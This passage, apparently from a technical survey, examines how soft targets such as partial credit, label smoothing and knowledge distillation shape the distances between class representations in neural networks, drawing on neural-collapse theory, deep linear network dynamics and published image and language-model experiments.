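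This gives 2 ln(0.85/0.11) = 4.09 within a pair and 2 ln(0.85/0.02) = 7.50 between pairs. The next table compares these targets with uniform smoothing and with a scrambled version that pairs the beaver with the truck and the otter with the car. The last three columns are squared distances.

| Target for a beaver (beaver, otter, car, truck) | to otter | to car | to truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.11, 0.02, 0.02 | 4.09 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
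| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| 0.85, 0.02, 0.02, 0.11 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 4.09 |

The scrambled grader works just as well as the sensible one, since the model contains no photographs that could favour either.

Uniform smoothing keeps the classes equally far apart. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out that the smoothed loss reaches its minimum only when all the wrong classes have equal probabilities, whereas the one-hot loss does not directly constrain differences among them. In the unconstrained features model, both losses lead to equal spacing.

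The squared distance depends on the logarithms of the probabilities. Halving a wrong class's share while the correct class's share stays the same therefore adds 1.39 to the squared distance, whether the wrong class's share falls from 0.10 to 0.05 or from 0.002 to 0.001. This means the tiny probabilities in which Hinton and colleagues saw a similarity structure could have a large effect on the geometry, if training reproduces them accurately.

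When targets are built from rewards and the reference policy is uniform, q_correct/q_other equals exp((r_correct − r_other)/β). The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the squared distance is 2(r_correct − r_other)/β. At β = 0.25, a pass/fail grader puts any two classes at a squared distance of 8. Half credit for the partner reduces this to 4 within a pair and leaves it at 8 between classes in different pairs.

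### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on the penalty on W and H as much as on the targets. If we halve the first coordinate of every representation in the example and double the matching classifier weights, all the probabilities stay the same, but the beaver is now farther from the otter, its near-miss, than from the car (squared distances of 4.09 and 3.41). Only the penalty rules out this change, which raises ‖W‖² + ‖H‖² from 19.1 to 31.4. A training method that does not lead to small, evenly split weights could match the same targets with quite different distances.

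Weight decay in real training is also not vanishingly small. In this example, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that weight decay moves a probability of λ from the correct class to each wrong one. With λ = 0.01, the predictions become 0.82, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.03, and the squared distances shrink to 3.84 within a pair and 6.62 between pairs. At λ = 0.185, beaver and otter coincide, while the squared distance between animals and vehicles is still 0.73. Strong weight decay therefore erases the distinctions within a pair before those between pairs.

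The calculation also assumes classes of equal size. Unequal sizes change the ratios between distances, while more images per class or different penalties on W and H rescale all the distances together and leave their ratio at 1.83. If the target matrix is not symmetric, as when "dog" earns credit for a poodle but "poodle" earns none for a dog, the distances still follow from the decomposition, but the short formula generally fails. The layer also needs at least K − 1 units to represent every distinction between classes.

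The choice of loss also matters. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses the model with squared error, where the network's outputs approximate the label vectors directly, without a logarithm. It proves that, with balanced classes, all inputs of a class share one representation, whatever the label vectors are. Rotating all the labels together rotates the classifier but leaves the representations unchanged. With squared error, the representations therefore depend only on the dot products between labels, which form a target similarity matrix.

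Under squared error, the same four targets give squared distances of 2(0.85 − 0.11) = 1.48 within a pair and 2(0.85 − 0.02) = 1.66 between pairs, if the bias carries no penalty and weight decay approaches zero. The ratio is only 1.12, so the near-miss class is only slightly closer than the others. Training directly on the grades 1, 0.5 and 0 would give squared distances of 1 and 2 instead. Massion and colleagues conjecture that only equally spaced labels lead to exactly equal spacing, but the question is still open, and they note that even label smoothing lacks a proof for squared error.

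A similar result holds for contrastive learning, which trains on pairs of inputs weighted by how similar they should be. Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, prove that when all weights are positive, the similarity of two representations at the lowest conceivable loss equals the logarithm of their pair's weight plus a constant. If pairs from different classes all have the same small positive weight, the classes end up equally spaced even when their sizes differ. If that weight is exactly zero, the angles between classes depend on class sizes.

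A grader's matrix of weights can imply distances between classes that training can only approximate. For example, weights of 0.37 for otter and seal, 0.37 for seal and walrus, and 0.0001 for otter and walrus imply distances of about 1, 1 and 3, which no three points can have. Vock and colleagues find a less obvious mismatch in an existing method that computes its weights from ordinary distances between labels but compares representations only by their angles. The method can reach its ideal loss only if the labels lie on a sphere.

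### When some answers get no credit

The formula fails if a target probability is exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Zeros are common in next-token prediction, the task of predicting the next word or word fragment of a text. The word after a given context varies across the training data, so each context has a soft label, but most of the vocabulary never follows that context and so has a target probability of zero.

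Zhao and colleagues show that the logits then split into two parts. One part grows without limit as weight decay approaches zero, pushing the logits of zero-probability answers ever further below the others. Its direction depends only on the support, the set of answers with nonzero probability. This direction is the logit matrix with the smallest sum of singular values among those that give the supported answers equal logits, at least one unit above the rest. The other part stays finite and sets the odds among the supported answers, so that the logits of answers i and j differ by ln(qᵢ/qⱼ).

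For the four classes, this means replacing each 0.02 with zero and raising the partner's share to 0.15. Beaver and otter now have the same support, so their squared distance stays finite, at 2 ln(0.85/0.15) = 3.47, while their distances from the vehicles grow without limit. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the squared distance between beaver and otter would be 0.81, and the vehicles would still move away without limit. Whether an answer gets any credit therefore shapes the overall geometry, while the exact amount affects only distances within groups that share credit.

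Since the vectors for beaver and otter keep growing while the distance between them does not, the angle between them shrinks toward zero. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. It is extremely slow in the four-class example. The cosine between beaver and otter is 0.76 when the predicted probability of each vehicle has fallen to 10⁻⁶, and it reaches 0.95 only when that probability falls to about 10⁻³⁰. The shares therefore still affect the angle after any finite amount of training.

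Small transformers showed the alignment more readily. Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 128-dimensional representations until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The training data were simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities among the model's context representations closely resembled those the theory predicted from the data alone. For example, contexts ending in "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" were close because similar sets of words can follow them. A 12-layer model trained on 100 full stories showed a similar pattern, but the researchers could compare it only with a simpler approximation based on how much the contexts' sets of possible next words overlap.

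It matters whether a grader gives a very bad answer a tiny probability or zero. A target built from finite rewards and a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the reference policy can produce, so the logits for those answers stay finite. A soft label that divides probability only within a category assigns zero to every answer outside it, so category boundaries dominate the distances between classes.

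### The strongest distinctions come first

These results describe the end point of training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives an exact solution for the course of training in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear steps between them. The network in the paper has one hidden layer, computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and learns by gradient descent on squared error. The solution assumes small random initial weights, a low learning rate and uncorrelated inputs.

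In one of their examples, the inputs are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the network learns properties such as being able to move or having petals. The singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs again yields a set of distinctions, with animals against plants the strongest of those between items. Each distinction develops independently. If its final strength is s and its initial strength is ε, its strength at time t is

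a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/ε)

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The time it takes to come within ε of its final value is approximately

learning time = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

A distinction that is twice as strong therefore takes roughly half as long to learn. An item's hidden representation has the coordinate √a(t) · v along each distinction, where v is the item's position on it, so the square-root split is the same as in the unconstrained features model. The staggered timing requires the hidden layer, because in a network with a single layer of weights, all distinctions approach their final strength at the same rate.

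For the four classes, suppose such a network learns to output the grades 1, 0.5 and 0. With inputs scaled as the theory assumes, animals against vehicles has a strength of 0.75 and each distinction within a pair has 0.25. Under a pass/fail grader all three have 0.5. Starting from ε = 0.001, the learning times are:

| Grader | Animals against vehicles | Within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| half credit for the partner | 8.8τ | 22.1τ |
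| pass/fail | 12.4τ | 12.4τ |

Half credit speeds up learning of the broad distinction and slows down learning of the fine one, so a network may learn sooner that the picture shows an animal but take longer to learn that it shows a beaver. This follows from the deep linear model and squared error. It may not carry over unchanged to reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers determine which rewards it receives.

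Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, connect this result to language models. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a suitable plant. They subtracted the mean from each context's column of the support matrix and decomposed the result. The strongest distinction was between plants and animals, and the next was between mammals and other animals. The transformer had learned the broad categories by epoch 20 and learned finer ones, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove this broad-to-fine order only for squared error, by reducing the unconstrained features model to the network that Saxe and colleagues solved. They observed the same order in experiments with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

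### Where real networks depart from the theory

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) lists proofs of neural collapse for several losses, for wide networks trained end to end, and for the optimal solutions of ResNets and transformers, but notes that what triggers collapse is still poorly understood. Beggas gives conditions under which representations take the collapsed form, but does not prove that training reaches it.

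*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) gives bounds that hold even when a model's predictions are imperfect. The final layer has one weight vector for each token (a word or part of one), and the distance between two of these vectors bounds, from above and below, how different the two tokens' contexts are. Each bound has an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the average prediction error, measured as a KL divergence, and p is the frequency of the rarer token. The difference between contexts is on a scale from 0 to 1, so to keep the error term below 0.1, ε has to be less than a hundredth of p. If the rarer token makes up one in 10,000 tokens, ε has to be below one in a million. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare tokens. By analogy, the geometry should be more reliable for answers that come up often in training.

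Language also violates the conditions of the original neural collapse results. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), these conditions include that classes have equal sizes and that nearly identical representations belong to the same class. But some words are far more frequent than others, and the same context can precede many different words. Vocabularies are also usually larger than the number of units in the last layer, whereas the proofs of Zhao and colleagues require at least as many units as words.

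A more basic limitation is that the model treats representations as free variables, but in a real network the input data and the architecture constrain them, as *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) points out. The same weights produce the beaver's and the otter's representations, and similar photographs tend to produce similar vectors. The model predicts that a network will adopt the scrambled pairing of beaver and truck as easily as the sensible one, but a real network first has to overcome the resemblance between beaver and otter photographs.

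Yang and colleagues tested this tension between inputs and labels both by merging classes and by randomly splitting each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two. The random split gave different labels to images that did not differ systematically. At one stage of training, the representations formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and only later separated into twenty, one for each new label. When classes were merged, the original classes remained distinguishable even after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues also proved, for a network with one hidden layer trained on simple synthetic data, that gradient descent keeps different clusters separable when they share a label. The unconstrained features model cannot produce this result because its loss does not include the inputs.

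It is also unclear how far the collapsed geometry extends beyond the training data. Yang and colleagues cite one group that found neural collapse only on training images and another that found it on test images and even new classes.

Finally, training usually stops before the loss reaches the minimum that the theory assumes, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for leading language models. But stopping early need not weaken the structure that partial credit creates. In the deep linear network trained on the grades 1, 0.5 and 0, the distinction between animals and vehicles has reached 92% of its final strength by time 6τ, while the one between beaver and otter has reached only about 7%. The squared distance between pairs is then 19 times that within a pair, compared with twice at the end of training. Measuring this network early would therefore greatly overestimate how close the grader makes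 its near-misses.

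## What label smoothing does to similarities between classes

Label smoothing mixes a one-hot label with the uniform distribution. With K classes and a smoothing rate α, the target for class k is

yₖ(1 − α) + α/K

where yₖ is the one-hot label. At α = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a beaver is 0.925 for beaver and 0.025 each for otter, car and truck. All the wrong answers earn the same small credit, so there are no near-misses. If a model's representations follow the grader's notion of closeness, smoothing should weaken the resemblance between beavers and otters.

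Unlike the one-hot loss, the smoothed loss depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong answers. If the network gives beaver 0.925, the smoothed loss is 0.35 when it splits the remaining 0.075 evenly and 0.45 when it puts 0.071 on otter and 0.002 on each vehicle. Smoothing therefore penalises the network for giving otter more probability than truck when the image shows a beaver.

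Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2016 to make image classifiers more accurate, and it spread because it usually helps a little. Müller and colleagues collected earlier results in which it lowered an ImageNet classifier's error from 23.1% to 22.8% and raised a translation model's BLEU score from 25.3 to 25.8.

### The plane through three templates

Müller and colleagues started from the link between logits and distances to the class templates. Smoothing sets the same target gap between the correct logit and every other logit, ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α). At α = 0.1, this gap is 3.6 for four classes and 9.1 for ImageNet's thousand. Each vector should therefore lie near its own template and equally far from all the others, as the unconstrained features model also predicts. One-hot labels set no such target, so the correct logit can keep growing.

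To check this, they chose three classes at a time, took the plane through the three templates, and projected the penultimate vectors of images from those classes onto it. For beavers, dolphins and otters in CIFAR-100, one-hot training gave broad clusters, while smoothing gave much tighter ones at the corners of a regular triangle. Airplanes, automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, although smoothing left accuracy on that dataset almost unchanged (86.7% against 86.8%).

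The most informative projection showed toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. With one-hot labels, the neighbouring poodle clusters blended gradually into the tench. With smoothing, that transition almost vanished, and the poodles lay along an arc, as points in a plane do when they are all equally far from the tench template. The two breeds remained hard to separate even on training images, so smoothing had not made all classes equally distant.

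The transition matters for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output probabilities. If some poodles look slightly more like a tench than others do, the student can learn this from those probabilities. Müller and colleagues used 600 pictures of airplanes and dogs to estimate how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image the network received. The estimate rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing. Late in training it stayed only slightly above log 2, the value for a network whose logits reveal only the class.

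Teachers trained with label smoothing also produced worse students. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with one-hot labels and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%. Those two teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing, a problem that an experiment on CIFAR-10 avoided. There, students of one-hot teachers beat students trained directly on smoothed labels, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than the directly trained ones and sometimes did worse.

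### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues disagreed in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They repeated the poodle projection with another network and also found tighter clusters, but noted that the two breeds had moved farther apart. They argued that this helps a student, because telling a toy poodle from a miniature one is the difficult part of the task, and a poodle's resemblance to a fish is unimportant. When they averaged the teacher's probabilities over all images of a class, they found that smoothing had flattened the averages but preserved the relations between classes.

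They also measured how much information smoothing removes, using the variance of the predicted probabilities within each class. Smoothing reduced this variance by about 3.5%, from 0.3217 to 0.3106, in a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and by only 0.0001 in the smaller ResNet-18. Longer training combined with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the variance to 0.2999 without smoothing.

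The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at temperature 1. On ImageNet, the two ResNet-50 teachers had almost the same accuracy, but the smoothed teacher produced better students than the one-hot teacher did. The ResNet-18 student reached 71.8% instead of 71.4%, and the ResNet-50 student reached 77.1% instead of 76.3%. On CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, the gains were larger, at 1.3 and 1.4 points, but the smoothed teacher was also 1.6 points more accurate, which could account for them.

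The two groups had partly measured different things. Müller and colleagues were concerned with differences among pictures of the same class, and Shen and colleagues with the distance between class averages. Smoothing can shrink the first and increase the second at the same time. That left the contradictory results for students, which Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, attributed to the temperature used in distillation. They trained students of both kinds of teacher at several temperatures. The table gives the percentage of test images each student classified correctly, averaged over three runs, with ResNet-50 teachers throughout:

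| Data and student | One-hot teacher, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | Smoothed teacher, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Birds, MobileNetV2 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 |

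At temperature T = 1, the teacher trained with label smoothing always produces the better student. At higher temperatures, this advantage shrinks or reverses, most clearly for the smaller students.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute this to what they call systematic diffusion. Even a teacher trained with label smoothing gives pictures of standard poodles higher probabilities for miniature and toy poodle than for unrelated classes. Raising the temperature brings these probabilities closer to that of the correct class, so the student's representations of standard poodles move toward those of the other poodles. This undoes the separation that Shen and colleagues found, which the students otherwise inherit.

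To measure the drift, they took ten classes of retrievers and snakes and compared each with 4 similar and 20 dissimilar classes. Going from T = 1 to T = 3, the relative distance to similar classes fell for all ten on training images, while the distance to dissimilar classes rose. The changes were small, between 0.4% and 2.8% for the ResNet-18 student. Larger changes also didn't correspond to larger losses in accuracy. The ResNet-50 student's distances changed by 0.7% to 3.7%, but it lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, compared with 5 for the ResNet-18. The one-hot teacher's ResNet-50 student lost 1.1 points over the same range of temperatures, so smoothing made little difference there.

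Another possible cause is that raising the temperature moves most of the teacher's probability to the wrong classes. In a perfectly smoothed ImageNet teacher with α = 0.1, the correct class has a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, but 0.09 at T = 2 and 0.02 at T = 3, with the rest shared among the other 999 classes. A student that reproduced the teacher's logits would be unaffected, because distillation divides both sets of logits by the same temperature. For a small student that cannot reproduce them, the distillation loss would mostly reflect how evenly it spreads probability over wrong answers. Real teachers are less perfectly smoothed, but this would fit the larger losses of the smaller students.

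Temperature explains the result on handwritten digits well, where Müller and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. It explains their CIFAR-10 result less well, because the smoothed teachers in that experiment used T = 1. Their one-hot teachers, though, could use any temperature from 1 to 16. When each teacher in the table uses its best temperature, the smoothed teacher's lead falls to about 0.1 points in two of the five rows, and the one-hot teacher leads by 0.2 points for MobileNetV2.

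All three groups found that smoothing tightens the clusters, and the two later ones agree that it moves similar classes apart. The general claim that smoothing makes models worse teachers has not held up, since at T = 1 it often makes them slightly better. It is still unclear why high temperatures hurt and what role smoothing plays in explaining distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smoothing and distillation helped about equally with a full dataset but not with a reduced one.

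### Faster collapse toward equal spacing

Most of the evidence that similar classes move apart came from images of poodles. Guo and colleagues tested for equal spacing across all classes of three image datasets, training networks for 800 epochs with either one-hot labels or a smoothing rate of 0.05. They measured how tightly each class clusters around its mean and how far the class means and the classifier's weights depart from equal spacing. Networks trained with smoothing improved faster on both measures and ended up closer to full neural collapse. At the same tightness within classes, they were also closer to equal spacing than networks trained on one-hot labels, so smoothing does more than speed up a process that would happen anyway.

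Guo and colleagues derived an exact solution for the unconstrained features model, in which the logits depend only on the sum of the smoothing rate and a term that grows with weight decay. Weight decay therefore has the same effect on the logits as additional smoothing. They also proved that the smoothed loss is better conditioned near the solution (its steepest and flattest directions differ less in curvature), which helps explain the faster convergence.

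Collapse was strongest at intermediate smoothing rates and weaker at very small or very large ones. As the rate approaches 1, the target becomes nearly uniform and contains almost no information about the correct class.

### What tighter classes cost on other tasks

A network that represents all pictures of a class alike is less useful for a task that depends on differences within the class. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or regularisers. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the penultimate layer for eight other datasets.

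They measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, using the angles between representations. For classes of equal size, this is the same as the CKA, based on cosine similarity, between the network's representations and the one-hot labels. In other words, it measures how closely the network's similarity matrix matches that of a pass/fail grader. The table shows four of the nine losses and two of the eight transfer tasks, with accuracies in percent:

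| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | CIFAR-100 | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 71.3 | 36.7 |
| squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 56.3 | 15.3 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. Kornblith and colleagues also varied the separation within a single loss, cosine softmax, which computes its logits from angles alone. Raising its temperature from 0.01 to 0.05 increased separation from 0.236 to 0.634 and ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%, but lowered accuracy on car models from 62.9% to 38.6%. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between losses, which differ in many ways.

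Label smoothing did worse than one-hot training on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was pets, where it raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%. Of the 37 breeds in that dataset, 25 are also ImageNet classes, so separating the ImageNet classes helps with the new task.

CKA showed consistent differences between losses only in about the last third of the network. When Kornblith and colleagues continued training the whole network on each new task instead of freezing it, one-hot labels and smoothing gave practically the same average accuracy, 86.2% and 86.3%. The evidence therefore supports the claim that smoothing changes the distances between representations near the output, but not that it lastingly changes the features in earlier layers.

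*MaxSup* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the loss in transfer accuracy, again with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Smoothing reduced the average distance within classes from 0.311 to 0.263 and accuracy on a linear transfer to CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 74.6%. Kornblith and colleagues had found a drop of only 0.8 points on the same dataset, from 92.4%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the set-up.

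Zhou and colleagues rewrite the extra loss from smoothing as

α(z_correct − z_average)

where z_average is the mean of all the logits. Relative to one-hot training, this term pushes the correct logit down and all the others up. That restrains overconfidence when the network is right. If the network mistakes a beaver for an otter, however, the same term favours a wider gap between the two logits in the wrong direction and so weakens the correction. Their alternative, MaxSup, pushes down the highest logit instead, whether or not it is correct. It preserved most of the transfer accuracy, at 81.0%.

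Neither class separation nor distance within classes is enough to predict how well representations will transfer. MaxSup had higher class separation than smoothing, 0.519 against 0.469, which does not fit the idea that separation itself harms transfer. Distance within classes seems a better explanation, since MaxSup kept it at 0.293, but a penalty on the size of all logits kept it at 0.284 and led to worse transfer than smoothing, at 72.4%.

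Label smoothing's effect on wrong predictions also harms selective classification, where a model may decline to answer when it is unsure. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) analyses how smoothing affects the highest logit differently depending on whether the prediction is right. Smoothing lowers that logit for correct answers and raises it for errors, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

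Whether smoothing is harmful depends on what the representations are used for. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of one image network on four unfamiliar datasets. Layers with stronger collapse, meaning tighter classes, were better at detecting inputs that belonged to none of the training classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse at supporting new classification tasks (−0.60).

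### Smoothing over a whole vocabulary

For a language model, the classes are tokens, and uniform smoothing gives a synonym of the correct word the same share of probability as a comma. Many contexts have several possible continuations, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a long context hardly ever occurs twice in the training data with different next tokens, so most labels are effectively one-hot. Smoothing therefore changes the targets considerably.

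Exactly equal spacing is usually impossible here, because there are more tokens than units in the penultimate layer. The translation model that Müller and colleagues studied had about 30,000 tokens but only 512 units. Their projections for translation still showed some of the features they had seen in images. They left distillation for translation to later work. Chandrasegaran and colleagues then found a small advantage for smoothed teachers at T = 1, with English-to-German BLEU scores of 25.1 against 24.9.

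Recent studies of language models have mostly tested whether smoothing makes confidence more accurate. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned open models to follow instructions, both without smoothing and with a smoothing rate of 0.1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on one of their three instruction datasets, smoothing reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 5.0 to 1.2 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. The benefit was much smaller for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' narrow layers and large vocabulary, which together limit how strongly the models can concentrate probability on one token. Such models are less prone to overconfidence, the only problem that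 smoothing corrects.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in every language it examined, including some unlikely to appear in the tuning data. It too uses smoothing as a remedy.

These studies leave the geometry of the representations largely unexamined. Huang and colleagues argue from theory that smoothing can lead a language model to learn more diverse features, whereas in image classifiers it reduces the variation within classes. Their evidence is that smoothing improves calibration, but smaller logits could also do that without changing which tokens or contexts the model represents as similar. A direct test would compare the distances between context representations in the same model fine-tuned with and without smoothing.

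## Whether distilled students take over the teacher's similarities

In distillation, the teacher gives each wrong class its own probability, which varies from image to image, whereas label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same probability. A teacher that puts 0.12 on "otter" and 0.002 on "truck" for a photograph of a beaver is therefore a grader that treats "otter" as a near-miss, although nobody had to specify this. *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton and colleagues with the term "dark knowledge" for the information hidden in a teacher network. Many later papers use the term for the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

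Distillation often makes students more accurate, but that doesn't mean student and teacher represent the same classes as similar. Most of the dispute about dark knowledge has been about accuracy.

### The loss and its temperature

Hinton and colleagues train the student on a weighted average of two cross-entropies (CE):

(1 − w) CE(y, p₁) + w T² CE(t_T, p_T)

Here y is the one-hot label, t_T and p_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and p₁ is the student's at temperature 1. The weight w divides the loss between the labels and the teacher, and the best results generally came from counting the labels much less than the teacher. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² compensates for this.

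The temperature T determines how much the teacher's small probabilities affect the student's training. For example, suppose a teacher has logits of 6, 4, 0 and 0 for beaver, otter, car and truck. One student matches these logits except for an otter logit that is 2 too low, and another matches them except for a truck logit that is 2 too low. At T = 1, the gradient that corrects the otter logit is 54 times as large as the one that corrects the truck logit. At T = 4, it is only 2.3 times as large. At very high temperatures, the gradient for each logit depends only on its difference from the teacher's, provided both sets of logits average zero, so distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's logits. In the unconstrained features model, the distances between classes follow from these logits, so a high temperature should also help the student reproduce the teacher's geometry.

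Small students may not be able to copy all of the teacher's similarities. On handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but a student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Hinton and colleagues took this as a sign that a very small student can benefit from ignoring the most negative logits.

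### Recognising a digit the student never saw

The teacher in these experiments made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network trained on labels alone made 146, and the same network made 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set (87%). Most of its mistakes occurred because the bias for class 3, a constant added to that class's logit, was much too low after training without any threes. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, though this figure is slightly inflated because they chose the increase using the test set.

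The student could learn to recognize 3s because the teacher's probabilities showed how much each 2, 5 or 8 looked like a 3. Those differences were enough to train the weights that detect a 3. With one-hot labels, every training image would have pushed the logit for 3 down. In a more extreme version, the student trained on only 7s and 8s. Its error rate on all ten digits was 47.3%, and correcting the biases for those two classes lowered it to 13.2%.

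So wrong-class probabilities can contain enough information to define a class. But students usually see examples of every class, and their improvement could have a different cause.

### The case for mere regularisation

Soft targets might help simply because they are soft, whatever similarities they contain. At T = 1, the distillation loss equals the cross-entropy with a single target, (1 − w)y + wt. Replacing the teacher's probabilities t with the uniform distribution gives exactly label smoothing with a rate of w. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes distillation as a learned form of label smoothing. On this account, distillation works mainly as a regulariser, keeping the student from fitting the training labels too closely, so a teacher with poor similarities should help almost as much as a good one.

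An earlier experiment had already tested this by scrambling the similarities. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students with the same architecture as their teachers on CIFAR-100. Some students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. For others, the researchers shuffled the probabilities among all classes except the teacher's top choice, which preserved their sizes but not which classes they belonged to. A third group learned from one-hot labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's highest probability for it, so the wrong classes contributed nothing. The table gives test errors in percent for four versions of the DenseNet architecture, named by depth and growth factor (how many features each block adds):

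| Network | Teacher | Full probabilities | Shuffled | Weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, full probabilities lowered the error by 0.99 points, shuffled ones by 0.38 and weighting by 0.11. Without correct information about similarity, more than half of the benefit disappears, but some remains. These proportions are rough because the error also depends on the random start. A second student of the smallest network, trained the same way from a different start, had an error of 17.61% instead of 16.95%.

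Yuan and colleagues used bad teachers instead of scrambled ones. Their student was MobileNetV2, a small image network that reached 68.4% on CIFAR-100 by itself. The gains are averages over three runs:

| Source of soft targets | Its accuracy (%) | Student's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 after one epoch | 15.5 | 2.27 |
| ResNet-18, fully trained | 75.9 | 2.67 |
| ResNet-50 after 50 epochs | 45.8 | 3.09 |
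| ResNet-50, fully trained | 78.2 | 2.66 |
| hand-made teacher | 100 | 2.50 |
| label smoothing | – | 0.94 |

A teacher that misclassified 85% of test images helped almost as much as the fully trained one. Distillation also worked with the student and teacher roles reversed. Using MobileNetV2 to teach ResNet-18 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.9% to 77.3%.

An inaccurate teacher can still have useful similarities, however. With 100 classes, 15.5% is about fifteen times the accuracy of guessing, and the theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests that a network learns broad distinctions, such as animals against vehicles, before fine ones. The half-trained ResNet-50 was even better as a teacher than the fully trained one. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that the information in a network's logits rises early in training and later declines. It also fits an argument that *A Statistical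 Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces to Menon and colleagues (2021): the best teacher is the one whose probabilities are closest to the true class probabilities, even if another teacher is more accurate.

The hand-made teacher avoids this objection because it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the wrong classes. A temperature of at least 20 then makes the target nearly uniform. At 20, the correct class gets 0.016 and each wrong class gets 0.010. This teacher helped almost as much as a real one, which is the strongest evidence in the paper for regularisation.

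This evidence is only about accuracy, and two students with the same accuracy could have quite different geometries. If representations follow the targets, a student of the hand-made teacher should place all classes equally far apart, while a student of ResNet-18 should place otters near beavers.

### Distillation with less data

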